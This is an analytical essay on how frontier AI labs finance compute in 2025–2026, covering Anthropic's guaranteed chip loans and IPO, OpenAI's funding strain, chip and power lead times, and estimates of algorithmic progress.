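If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips. The proceeds go first to the A1 and A2 lenders, and Broadcom covers what they are still owed, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion. If Anthropic defaulted with all $34.5 billion outstanding and the chips sold for $20 billion, the A1 and A2 lenders would get that $20 billion and another $10 billion from Broadcom. The B lenders would get nothing, because they would recover money only if the chips sold for more than $30 billion.

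The interest rates give a rough idea of how worried the lenders were. Assume that A2 is perfectly safe and that B lenders lose everything in a default. If p is the chance of default in a given year, the two loans are equally attractive when

(1 − p) × 1.085 = 1.0575

This gives a p of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. If the B lenders expected to recover half their money, p would be about 5% a year. Lenders also charge extra for unusual loans that are hard to resell, so the risk they had in mind may have been lower. Either way, they were betting that the rent would be paid, since a B lender earns the same 8.5% whether Anthropic merely survives or builds AGI.

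Broadcom's promise made the loan cheaper, but it is uncertain by how much. The 2.75-percentage-point gap between A2 and B also reflects A2's right to be repaid first, so Epoch AI treats the gap as the most the promise could be worth. On $24 billion, that maximum is $660 million a year.

The buildings are financed in a similar way. Five project companies, one for each site, borrowed the $15.2 billion to build data centers with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for servers. Fluidstack, a data center operator, will rent the buildings and lease the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, the developer TeraWulf has committed to finishing the buildings, and Fluidstack's lease will last at least ten years. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a final payment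 toward the debt. In return, Google received rights to acquire TeraWulf shares. Lenders still charged 7.75% on the $3.2 billion for this site. Epoch AI attributes the rate partly to the risk of construction delays, which Google's promise does not cover because it only takes effect when the lease begins.

Broadcom and Google take these risks because they profit when Anthropic uses more TPUs. They also finance Anthropic directly. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom accepts up to $42 billion of notes, a form of IOU, in place of rent on chips. The interest is 9% a year, and Anthropic adds it to the debt every quarter instead of paying it. At that rate, $1 billion of unpaid rent would grow to $1.56 billion in five years. Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets,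 so it doesn't have to commit that money on expected growth alone.

### Would lenders do the same for everyone?

From this case, Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the binding constraint on frontier compute in the near term. The timing of the loans supports this conclusion, because investors arranged much of the debt in early 2026, before Anthropic's annualized revenue jumped from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May. They were lending to a company that had not yet earned close to the sums involved.

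But only $4.5 billion of the nearly $50 billion, about 9%, came from lenders without backing from Broadcom or Google. The case shows that investors will lend a great deal on the credit of large, established suppliers, but it is much weaker evidence of how much they will lend on a lab's own credit.

Suppliers can't extend their credit without limit. Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the deal for more than 20 gigawatts of compute by 2028, with OpenAI among the users. If each gigawatt needed a guarantee like the first, Broadcom would be promising up to $580 billion. The real figure would be lower, because the first deal covers somewhat more than a gigawatt and Broadcom's exposure shrinks as the labs pay their rent. Still, a guarantee is only useful if lenders think the guarantor could pay. A slump in AI would also strain all the protections at once, because labs would struggle to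 pay rent just as used chips lost value and Broadcom's own sales fell.

Anthropic is also an unusually successful borrower. Lenders in early 2026 knew its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and its growth since then has made their decision look good. A lab with stalled sales would find it harder to borrow, and so might OpenAI, which spent far more than it earned in 2025. Nobody knows yet how these loans will perform, since lenders expect to have paid out only about $24 billion of the $34.5 billion for chips by summer 2027.

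Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 was a second test, this time of investors who would share in the profits. On November 10, Anthropic (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares, including some from existing holders, at $70 to $78 each. Buyers bought 980 million at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion. The banks then used an option to buy another 147 million shares. By the closing, Anthropic (2026) had received $91.6 billion from the public offering, before fees, and $26.0 billion from a private sale to seven chip and cloud companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Broadcom and Google.

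The $26.0 billion is weaker evidence of belief in Anthropic's future, because companies that sell to the AI industry have other reasons to keep a large buyer well funded. Broadcom and Google would also now lose in more than one way if Anthropic failed. But the public offering alone was larger than any before it, and it came after a quarter in which Anthropic slowed down and lost money.

Together, the two sales brought in $117.6 billion. That would pay for nearly three years of compute at the third quarter's rate, or about 14 months if spending kept growing fourfold a year. Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before the offering and still had $131 billion of it, which suggests that a lack of cash wasn't holding the lab back. But the old and new money together come to about $250 billion, and in late October Mowshowitz put Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.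 Revenue has to pay for most of the difference. The cash reserve makes landlords and lenders more willing to sign, and Anthropic would become a riskier tenant if it spent the reserve freely.

Epoch AI's conclusion looks right for Anthropic in 2026. How much more computing power the lab orders depends largely on how much rent its leaders dare to promise.

### Buying too much or too little

Amodei discussed that decision in his February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He had a hunch that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" would arrive within one to three years. Patel asked why Anthropic was not buying as much compute as it could get. Amodei answered that he was much less certain about when the revenue would follow. It might take a year or two after the technology arrived, or conceivably five, and the rent on the data centers would be due in the meantime.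 Even if AI could invent cures for every disease, those cures would still have to be tested, manufactured and approved by regulators.

A small error in the growth rate becomes a large one when a lab has to order early. The $1 trillion purchase that Amodei ruled out assumed two years of tenfold growth. If growth turned out to be fivefold, revenue would reach $250 billion, a quarter of the plan. Over one year, the same mistake would leave the lab with half. In general,

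actual revenue ÷ planned revenue = (actual growth ÷ expected growth)^years ahead

Amodei's approach is to order enough compute for a good outcome but not the best one, and to accept that Anthropic will sometimes have too little for its customers. He thought some rivals had not "written down the spreadsheet".

Patel objected that a lab with a country of geniuses could put them to work on AI research, and that a lab spending $1 trillion a year would beat one spending $300 billion. Amodei agreed that the extra compute would help somewhat, but said the bigger spender might go bankrupt first. He also argued that research has diminishing returns, so the last $20 billion of a very large budget may be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers.

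Amodei's answer depends on how soon AGI would make money. If the winner of the race could quickly earn trillions, a lab could reasonably gamble on paying for its compute out of those earnings. If the money takes years to arrive, a lab could win the race and still go bankrupt. Amodei believes strongly in AGI but only moderately in fast revenue, and a lab that rents its compute bases its budget on how soon it expects revenue.

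He also suggested that profit in this business comes mostly from errors in forecasting demand. In his simplified example, a lab pays $100 billion a year for compute and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, leaving a $50 billion profit. If demand falls short of the forecast, the lab has more chips for research but may lose money. If demand exceeds it, the lab shifts chips from research to serving customers, and profit rises.

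Anthropic's results in 2026 partly fit Amodei's example. In its prospectus, the company said that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute and that it had underestimated its needs in the past. In the first half of the year it brought in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent, by Mowshowitz's account. In the third quarter it rented expensive compute at short notice and made an operating loss. Amodei's example leaves out the possibility that a lab that orders too little compute can try to make up the difference later, at a worse price.

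Zuckerberg worries more about building too slowly. In September 2025 he said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars was a smaller risk than, for example, preparing for superintelligence in five years when it is possible in three. Lazarus (2025) reported in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* that he also called a collapse "definitely a possibility", comparing AI data centers to the railroads and the dot-com boom. But he said Meta's survival did not depend on AI, whereas it was unclear how long OpenAI and Anthropic could keep raising money. A $200 billion mistake would hurt Meta and could destroy Anthropic, so the heads of the two companies could agree about AGI and still buy very different amounts of compute.

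OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also warned of a bubble, saying that smart people get overexcited about "a kernel of truth". OpenAI later planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. One possible explanation, based on the contest model, is that a lab that cuts back alone lowers its chance of winning, even if it thinks the whole industry is spending too much.

### Chips, memory and power

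Amodei also told Patel that one reason Anthropic had not signed up for $10 trillion of compute starting in mid-2027 was that "it can't be produced". A lab can buy compute quickly only if someone has already built it. For larger orders, it has to wait for construction, then for power, and eventually for new chip factories. Epoch AI estimated these lead times in 2025.

| What the lab needs | Size of the investment | Lead time |
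|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds roughly a year to the lead time. Investors prefer to scale up in stages and check the returns from each stage before paying for the next, so longer lead times also delay each new round of investment. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035.

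So far, the slowdown has not shown up in OpenAI's or Anthropic's compute spending. Companies can also shorten lead times. Elon Musk's company xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data center in 122 days, instead of the usual one to two years. Anthropic and Fluidstack shortened the wait by working with several developers at once, each with a site and a power connection already in place. These methods work best for buildings. A chipmaker that wants to upgrade a factory has to wait 12 to 18 months just for the equipment, most of which comes from one company, ASML.

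Memory is another constraint. AI chips need fast memory right beside the processor. According to Epoch AI, this memory made up 63% of the chips' component costs by May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A chip designer that can't get enough of it can't ship finished chips, even if it has plenty of processors.

Global Data Center Hub considers power the tightest limit on Anthropic's data centers. Anthropic plans to run some sites on gas-fired generators built beside them, and it has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data center company's power purchases. It has also promised to cover any increases its data centers cause in consumers' electricity prices. With each of these steps, Anthropic commits money to shorten the wait for power, although gas plants also take time to build.

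Amodei estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple each year, reaching around 300 gigawatts in 2029. However, the largest cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year. At that rate, the industry would build about 60 gigawatts in 2029 if the cost of a gigawatt stays about the same.

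### Telling a shortage of money from a shortage of chips

A lab that can't get the compute it wants may be short of money, or there may be no more chips to buy. The two can look alike from outside, but they have opposite effects on prices. If labs run out of money first, their spending stalls while factories keep producing, so chips sit idle and rental prices fall. If chips run out first, labs keep offering more money, and spending grows faster than supply. Since spending is the amount of compute used multiplied by its price, either the price rises or the labs take chips from other users.

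The figures for 2025 and early 2026 suggest a shortage of chips, at least for the two leading buyers. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and Anthropic's probably faster, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. The 30% rise in the price of a chip-hour by May 2026 is stronger evidence, because AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year, which should lower rents. The growth rates are less certain because they rest on only a few years of data, and Epoch AI calls its estimates for individual labs tentative.

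How much new funding speeds up the race depends on whether chips are scarce. When chips are plentiful, a lab that raises more money adds to the total compute devoted to AI, but when they are scarce, much of the money goes into higher prices or moves existing chips from one user to another. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, with the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips, from a rival lab. Forlini reported that by October, Anthropic's deals with SpaceX, which now owns that lab, gave it access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. Anthropic gained a lot of capacity, but the same chips could have trained its rival's models. A fundraising boom during a shortage can therefore change which lab leads without speeding up the field much, at least until new factories and power plants open.

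The leading labs can grow faster than the world's supply only while other people have chips to give up. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples, their share after t years is

20% × (4/3)^t

It doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as chip production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. At that scale, money replaces chips as the limit again, because someone has to pay for the factories and power plants years before a lab can rent what they produce.

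The people who build chip factories have to believe in demand that is further in the future than anyone else in the supply chain does. In early 2024, Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, and investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief. Based on Epoch AI's lead times, a factory ordered then would open in 2028 or 2029.

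## What labs do when the money runs short

In 2024, three startups that had set out to build general-purpose AI reached the limit of what they could spend, and the leaders of all three left for richer firms.

Inflection had raised about $1.5 billion and planned a cluster of 22,000 H100 chips. In March 2024 it announced a model it described as close to GPT-4. Twelve days later Microsoft hired Inflection's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, and most of its staff. Microsoft also paid a reported $650 million, mainly to license Inflection's models. Adept had raised about $415 million to build AI that operates ordinary software. In June 2024 Amazon hired Adept's chief executive and much of its team. Adept said that its original plan would have required it to spend a lot of its attention on fundraising.

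In August, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. Character.AI had millions of users but had raised less than $200 million. After the deal, it kept its chatbot and relied more on other companies' models. Its interim chief executive later said that even a very large startup would struggle to finance frontier training.

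The three companies had raised about $2.1 billion in total, less than half of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 alone, so total spending on the race hardly changed. The people who moved kept working, with more chips than before. Shazeer became one of the technical leaders of Gemini, Google's main family of models, and Suleyman took over a new AI division at Microsoft that has since trained its own large models. Google paid about fourteen times what investors had put into Character.AI, which makes sense if researchers are worth most to a company that already has the compute for their experiments. Losing three entrants slowed the race little, if at all. The race may also have lost some ideas because fewer companies were choosing their own research, but nobody can measure that.

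Investors kept funding new labs. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 and said it would sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. By spring 2025 it had raised about $3 billion. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 before it had released a product. Investors will evidently put a few billion dollars into labs with no product, but at OpenAI's 2026 rate of spending on compute, $2 billion would last about two weeks. Both startups also lost founders to labs with more compute. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left Thinking Machines to return to OpenAI in January 2026.

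### Renting chips to a rival

Elon Musk's lab xAI, now part of SpaceX, had plenty of chips but far fewer customers than OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2026, it agreed to rent Anthropic all of the Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equaled about half the compute xAI had been using at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic had spent on compute in 2025, and thought it might include a large premium.

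In the contest model, supplying compute to a rival looks strange for a lab owner who believes in the prize. If each lab's chance of winning is its share of the five leading labs' compute at the end of 2025, moving Colossus 1 from SpaceX to Anthropic cuts SpaceX's chance from 10% to 5% and raises Anthropic's from 19% to 24%. If Musk valued the prize at $4 trillion, SpaceX would lose about $200 billion of expected winnings, while all of its deals with Anthropic could bring in at most $120.5 billion through 2029.

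But the rent can also pay for new chips. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run, so $15 billion in rent would cover about 1.8 gigawatts for a year. SpaceX has been aiming to expand Colossus 2 to the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, more than twice what xAI used at the end of 2025. It may be giving up some compute now to have more later, which makes sense if Musk expects the race to last long enough for the new chips to matter. The lease is therefore only weak evidence that he has lost interest in winning. The industry kept spending, and Anthropic kept the leased chips running. The deal suggests that a lab with too few customers can raise money by leasing chips to a rival with more customers than it can serve.

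The arrangement is also easy to undo. Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026) cites an HSBC estimate that SpaceX's deals with Anthropic and Google bring in $22 million to $50 million a year per megawatt. Five-year contracts elsewhere bring in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. In return for the higher price, Anthropic and Google can leave on 90 days' notice after an initial period. By the end of November, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, was describing how Anthropic was handing chips back and SpaceX was cutting its rents. SpaceX could lose much of this income within months, which would give it back chips for training its own models but leave it less money to expand.

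### OpenAI in late 2026

For four years after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI had little trouble raising more money than it asked for. In September 2026 it sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but demand fell short. At the end of October, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* that some investors had cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares. OpenAI lowered the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion.

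By the start of December, OpenAI had secured about $11 billion of its $20 billion funding round and given investors more time to provide the rest, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). A financial adviser told the Financial Times that not one wealthy client had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) lists hard-to-follow finances and overly fast use of cash among the investors' complaints.

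OpenAI's sales had also stalled. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. The Wall Street Journal attributed the stall partly to the poor reception of the company's latest model, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing" and that its annualized revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter. Two months is a short record, but the change was abrupt, since revenue had grown 50% between the second and third quarters.

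Meanwhile, costs rose faster than planned. In February OpenAI had expected to burn $25 billion of cash in 2026, meaning it would pay out that much more than it took in. By December it expected to burn $45 billion, according to 财联社's *OpenAI“烧钱”猛如虎* (2026). It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter. Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026) adds that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in 2027, even if revenue triples from $35 billion to about $105 billion.

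OpenAI held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The higher figure may include money it raised later or assets other than cash. If the full $130 billion is available to spend, it would last about three years at the forecast rate. The $9 billion missing from the funding round would cover about ten weeks.

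A long stall in sales would do far more damage. If OpenAI's 2027 revenue were $50 billion instead of $105 billion and its costs stayed the same, it would burn $95 billion that year, a rate that would use up $130 billion in about 16 months. Costs would fall somewhat, because serving fewer customers takes less compute. Even so, the company's plans depend much more on revenue from customers than on the money it was seeking from investors in December.

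### Whether OpenAI has cut anything

OpenAI's compute commitments are several times larger than its cash. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts in mid-November, including $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. The count uses the maximum value of each contract, so OpenAI may pay less. In a July presentation, OpenAI projected $856 billion of spending on computing power and infrastructure by 2030, compared with the roughly $600 billion it had given investors in February, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). The two figures may not cover exactly the same spending, but neither suggests that OpenAI was planning a smaller program as its costs rose.

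Nvidia reduced its financial support for OpenAI twice in 2026. Early in the year it replaced a letter of intent to invest $100 billion with a $30 billion share purchase, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). In August it reduced a proposed guarantee for an OpenAI data center project in Ohio. Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*, put the initial commitment at less than $120 billion, down from as much as $250 billion. With a smaller guarantee, OpenAI may have to build in stages or pay more to borrow, but neither change shows that it gave up any computing power.

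The known delays have causes other than a shortage of money. Some sites of Stargate, OpenAI's data center program with Oracle and SoftBank, fell behind because of problems with power and permits. In November OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for capacity in 2027. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) attributes this to the US elections, in which candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won.

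The evidence does not yet show that money is a binding constraint on OpenAI. Trouble raising funds has changed its terms and timetable, but there is no sign that the company cut a training run or dropped a data center because it couldn't pay.

Money could still become a constraint soon. In July, OpenAI projected that it would burn $278 billion between 2026 and 2030. If that total still holds, subtracting the latest forecasts for 2026 and 2027 leaves $193 billion for 2028 through 2030. If OpenAI starts 2027 with $130 billion and burns $40 billion that year, it would have $90 billion left to cover those three years. Investors or lenders would have to provide the other $100 billion or so. Labs order compute early, so doubts about that funding could reduce OpenAI's orders in 2027, long before it runs out of cash.

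### Why compute keeps growing after a funding shock

When funding falls, a lab's computing power doesn't shrink right away. A reader of the writer Benjamin Todd argued to him that AI progress depends on growing investment and a growing number of researchers, and that a crash would stop both. Todd agreed that a large and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI a lot, but said that past investment has already determined much of the growth to come. The effects of a cut might therefore not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investors back. The reader had not considered this and changed their mind about how easily lower investment and slower progress would reinforce each other.

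A calculation shows how large this cushion is. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute tripled in the past year to 100 units, so 67 of those units are new. Suppose also that a dollar buys 30% more compute each year and that no chips wear out.

| What happens to spending on new chips | Stock after one year | Stock after two years |
|---|---|---|
| It rises enough to keep tripling the stock | 300 | 900 |
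| It stays the same | 187 | 299 |
| It falls by half | 143 | 200 |
| It stops | 100 | 100 |

Even with half the spending, the stock of AI chips would double in two years. But capability gains depend more on the number of doublings than on the number of chips. With flat spending, the stock would double only half as many times in two years as it would if it kept tripling. The race would continue, but compute would contribute about half as much to its pace. Chips already on order would delay this slowdown, because they would keep arriving for a year or more.

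A shock can also make compute cheaper. 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026) reported that in late November 2026, rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell 30% to 40% within weeks. After a fall that large, a lab that was free to sign new contracts could lose a third of its budget and still rent about as much compute as before.

Falling chip rents can be a sign that buyers are short of money, and higher financing costs had cooled demand. But new US export controls had also left more chips on the American market, and delays in building data centers had reduced demand for chips to put in them. SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, while Musk said prices for the large clusters used in training were still rising. Startups that run modest experiments probably gained more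 from the glut than frontier labs did.

As in Amodei's example, labs can also move compute between customers and research. Suppose OpenAI split its compute evenly between the two in 2026, as it did in 2025, and reserved enough for customers to meet its revenue target. If revenue came in 20% below target, a fifth of the customer compute would be spare. Giving it to researchers would raise research compute by 20% at little extra cost, so weak sales could speed up a lab's research for a while. A lab that needs cash quickly would rather move compute from research to customers, but it can do that only if it has customers waiting.

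Some developers resell spare compute to other firms. Brokers told The Information that a well-known AI startup was doing this even though its own AI business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. Faisal (2026) explains in *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power* that developers had signed long rental contracts to secure scarce chips and had to keep paying for them between training runs.

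### What makes a shortage worse

When funding falls, a lab with fixed rent has to cut its other spending. Suppose a lab spends $50 billion a year, including $35 billion in fixed rent. If its funding falls by $5 billion, or 10%, it has to cut everything else by a third. It would hire fewer people and stop renting chips on short-term contracts, but it would keep its leased chips running because it has to pay for them anyway. Fixed rent keeps a lab racing longer than its finances justify and raises the risk that it will then fail suddenly. Even if the lab failed, the landlord or lender could rent the chips to someone else.

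Anthropic has limited room to back out of its contracts. AIStockWire marked $441.7 billion of them as non-cancelable, although Anthropic can leave some of these if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic can partly cancel another $218 billion. OpenAI has not published the terms of most of its contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much it could drop in a crisis.

The various sources of money can also dry up at the same time. When Todd first wrote about a possible crash, he thought AI shares could fall without much effect on investment, because the largest cloud companies earn steady revenue. He is now less confident, because debt funds much more of the construction than it did then. Events in the autumn of 2026 supported his doubts. Between October 6 and November 5, shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which borrow heavily to rent chips to AI companies, lost at least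 half their value, according to 字母榜's *风口浪尖的数据中心，开始放低姿态* (2026). The cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. Part of the cause was fear of local restrictions on data centers, so an obstacle to construction also became a financial problem.

A lab with plenty of cash might still run short of compute if its data center provider can't borrow. Microsoft withdrew from a plan to rent up to 1.35 gigawatts from Nscale, a British data center company. In October, 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, reported that Anthropic has a $45 billion contract with Nscale and could cancel it if Nscale can't finance the site in West Virginia or deliver on time. Anthropic would then owe nothing for that site, but it would also lose the chips.

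A lab's money problems can also hurt the companies that rent it compute. CoreWeave's shares fell 12% on December 4, after the report of OpenAI's flat revenue, although Nvidia's chief executive had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before. EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026) cites Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, who thinks the largest cloud companies are fairly safe in the near term. He sees more risk for companies that mainly rent out compute, because they depend on expensive financing and continued demand. OpenAI also pays a lot to borrow, because it has no rating from the major credit agencies. Two investors told the Financial Times that it might have to list its shares at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless market sentiment improves quickly.

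A lower share price also makes it harder to keep staff, since labs pay researchers partly in shares. In December, OpenAI sought a valuation about a tenth lower than the one it sought in September, and it lowered the value it put on its employees' shares by about as much. If researchers begin to leave, investors have another reason to hold back. Most of the people who left Inflection, Adept and Character.AI in these deals went straight to a richer competitor, so departures that badly hurt one lab may do very little to slow the race as a whole.

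## Whether cheaper training loosens the limit

A lab that can't raise more money can still build better models if training gets cheaper. Chips do more calculation per dollar every year, and software progress reduces the amount of calculation a lab needs. If the combined gain is large enough, a lab could lose half its budget and still improve its models.

### How researchers measure software progress

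The usual measure of software progress is how quickly the training compute needed for a fixed capability falls. Suppose a lab needed 10^25 operations to train a model to a certain test score last year, and needs 10^24 this year. Software progress over the year was 10×. If the lab still uses 10^25 operations this year, its effective compute is 10^26, because it would have needed that much to train an equally good model with last year's methods.

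Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, describes two ways to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Researchers can choose a capability level, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them, or they can fit an equation for how capability depends on compute and date. Both methods require each model's training compute, capability and release date. Data are limited because labs often keep the compute secret and most benchmarks (standard tests) become too easy for new models within a few years. Including error bars, the estimates Ho collected range from about 1.1× to 300× a year.

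The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given performance falls by a factor of about 3 each year. Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published it in 2024 after studying 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems.

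Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the short lives of benchmarks by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They related a model's capability, C, to its training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a lab gains from more compute, and b is the quality of its software. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimates are 0.168 for k and 0.297 for the yearly rise in b, so the compute needed falls by a factor of about 6 each year.

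The answer depends heavily on k, which was estimated from only 12 models in three generations of Meta's Llama. The generation that gained most from extra compute gives a rate of about 4× a year, and the one that gained least gives about 20×, because software has to explain whatever improvement compute doesn't. Ho has also conceded a problem with the 2024 estimate, which assumed that all labs had equally good software at any given time. Correcting for this could make the estimated growth rate much higher, or cut it to as little as a ninth.

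### Catching up is faster than leading

Aaron Scher estimated a much higher figure in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Scher took capability scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and compute estimates from Epoch AI. For each of a dozen score levels, Scher listed the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The median rate at which the required compute fell was 16× a year, and an average weighted toward the levels with more data was almost 60×.

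The separate lines range from 2× to 30,000× a year, so neither figure is precise. A commenter suspected that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 had inflated the result because their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44× but the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew that objection but raised others that are harder to dismiss. Developers of newer models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, so some of the compute saved in training is used to run them instead. Scher's best guess, after weighing other evidence, was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

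Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba make the estimate more believable. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance would fall by a factor of about 40 a year.

Scher measured how fast developers catch up to a capability that someone else has already reached. Latecomers know that the capability is possible, may know how the leader achieved it, and can train on the leader's outputs. Frontier labs lack these advantages. The cost of matching a new capability can therefore fall very quickly, while frontier labs improve more slowly on a fixed budget.

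*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a similar gap in data on 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold. At the frontier, software improvements that all developers shared multiplied effective compute by only 7.5, while the best model's physical compute rose almost 5,000-fold. The paper attributed 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute.

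The 5,000-fold rise is doubtful because it rests on an outside estimate that OpenAI used about 4×10^27 operations to train GPT-4.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by an international group of experts, says only that the largest runs have probably passed 10^26. Compute was still the dominant factor when Mertens and colleagues left out the models with such estimates. But their main analysis excludes reasoning models, and when they added the ten in their data, frontier progress appeared to depend somewhat less on compute.

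### The most recent estimates

In February 2026, Ho estimated software progress at around 10× a year, including gains from post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Estimates published since are not clearly higher. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about 10× a year and calls this conservative. But that total includes 1.5× from better hardware and 2.5× from higher spending, which leaves about 2.7× for software.

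*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) combines four estimates into an efficiency gain of 2.5× a year, mainly in the compute needed to run a model on a fixed task. This rate affects how many AI researchers a lab could run on its chips, but it is only indirect evidence about the cost of training.

| Estimate | What it covers | Rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
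| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (with updated data) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Mostly pre-training | 6× | 1–50× |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 2–200× (around a best guess of 20×) |
| Ho for Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10× | 2–50× |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Mainly running models | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |

Some of the measured progress may have little to do with better algorithms. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, argues that, apart from the Transformer (the design behind most current language models), improvements to the core learning algorithm have added perhaps 10× in total since 2018. It credits much of the rest to better data and to engineering work that eventually reaches a limit.

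One of the essay's examples is nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat costs $73, roughly 600 times less after seven years. The essay suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by 6×, better algorithms by 5×, engineering by 2.5× and better data by 8×. The gains other than hardware multiply to 100× in seven years, or slightly less than 2× a year.

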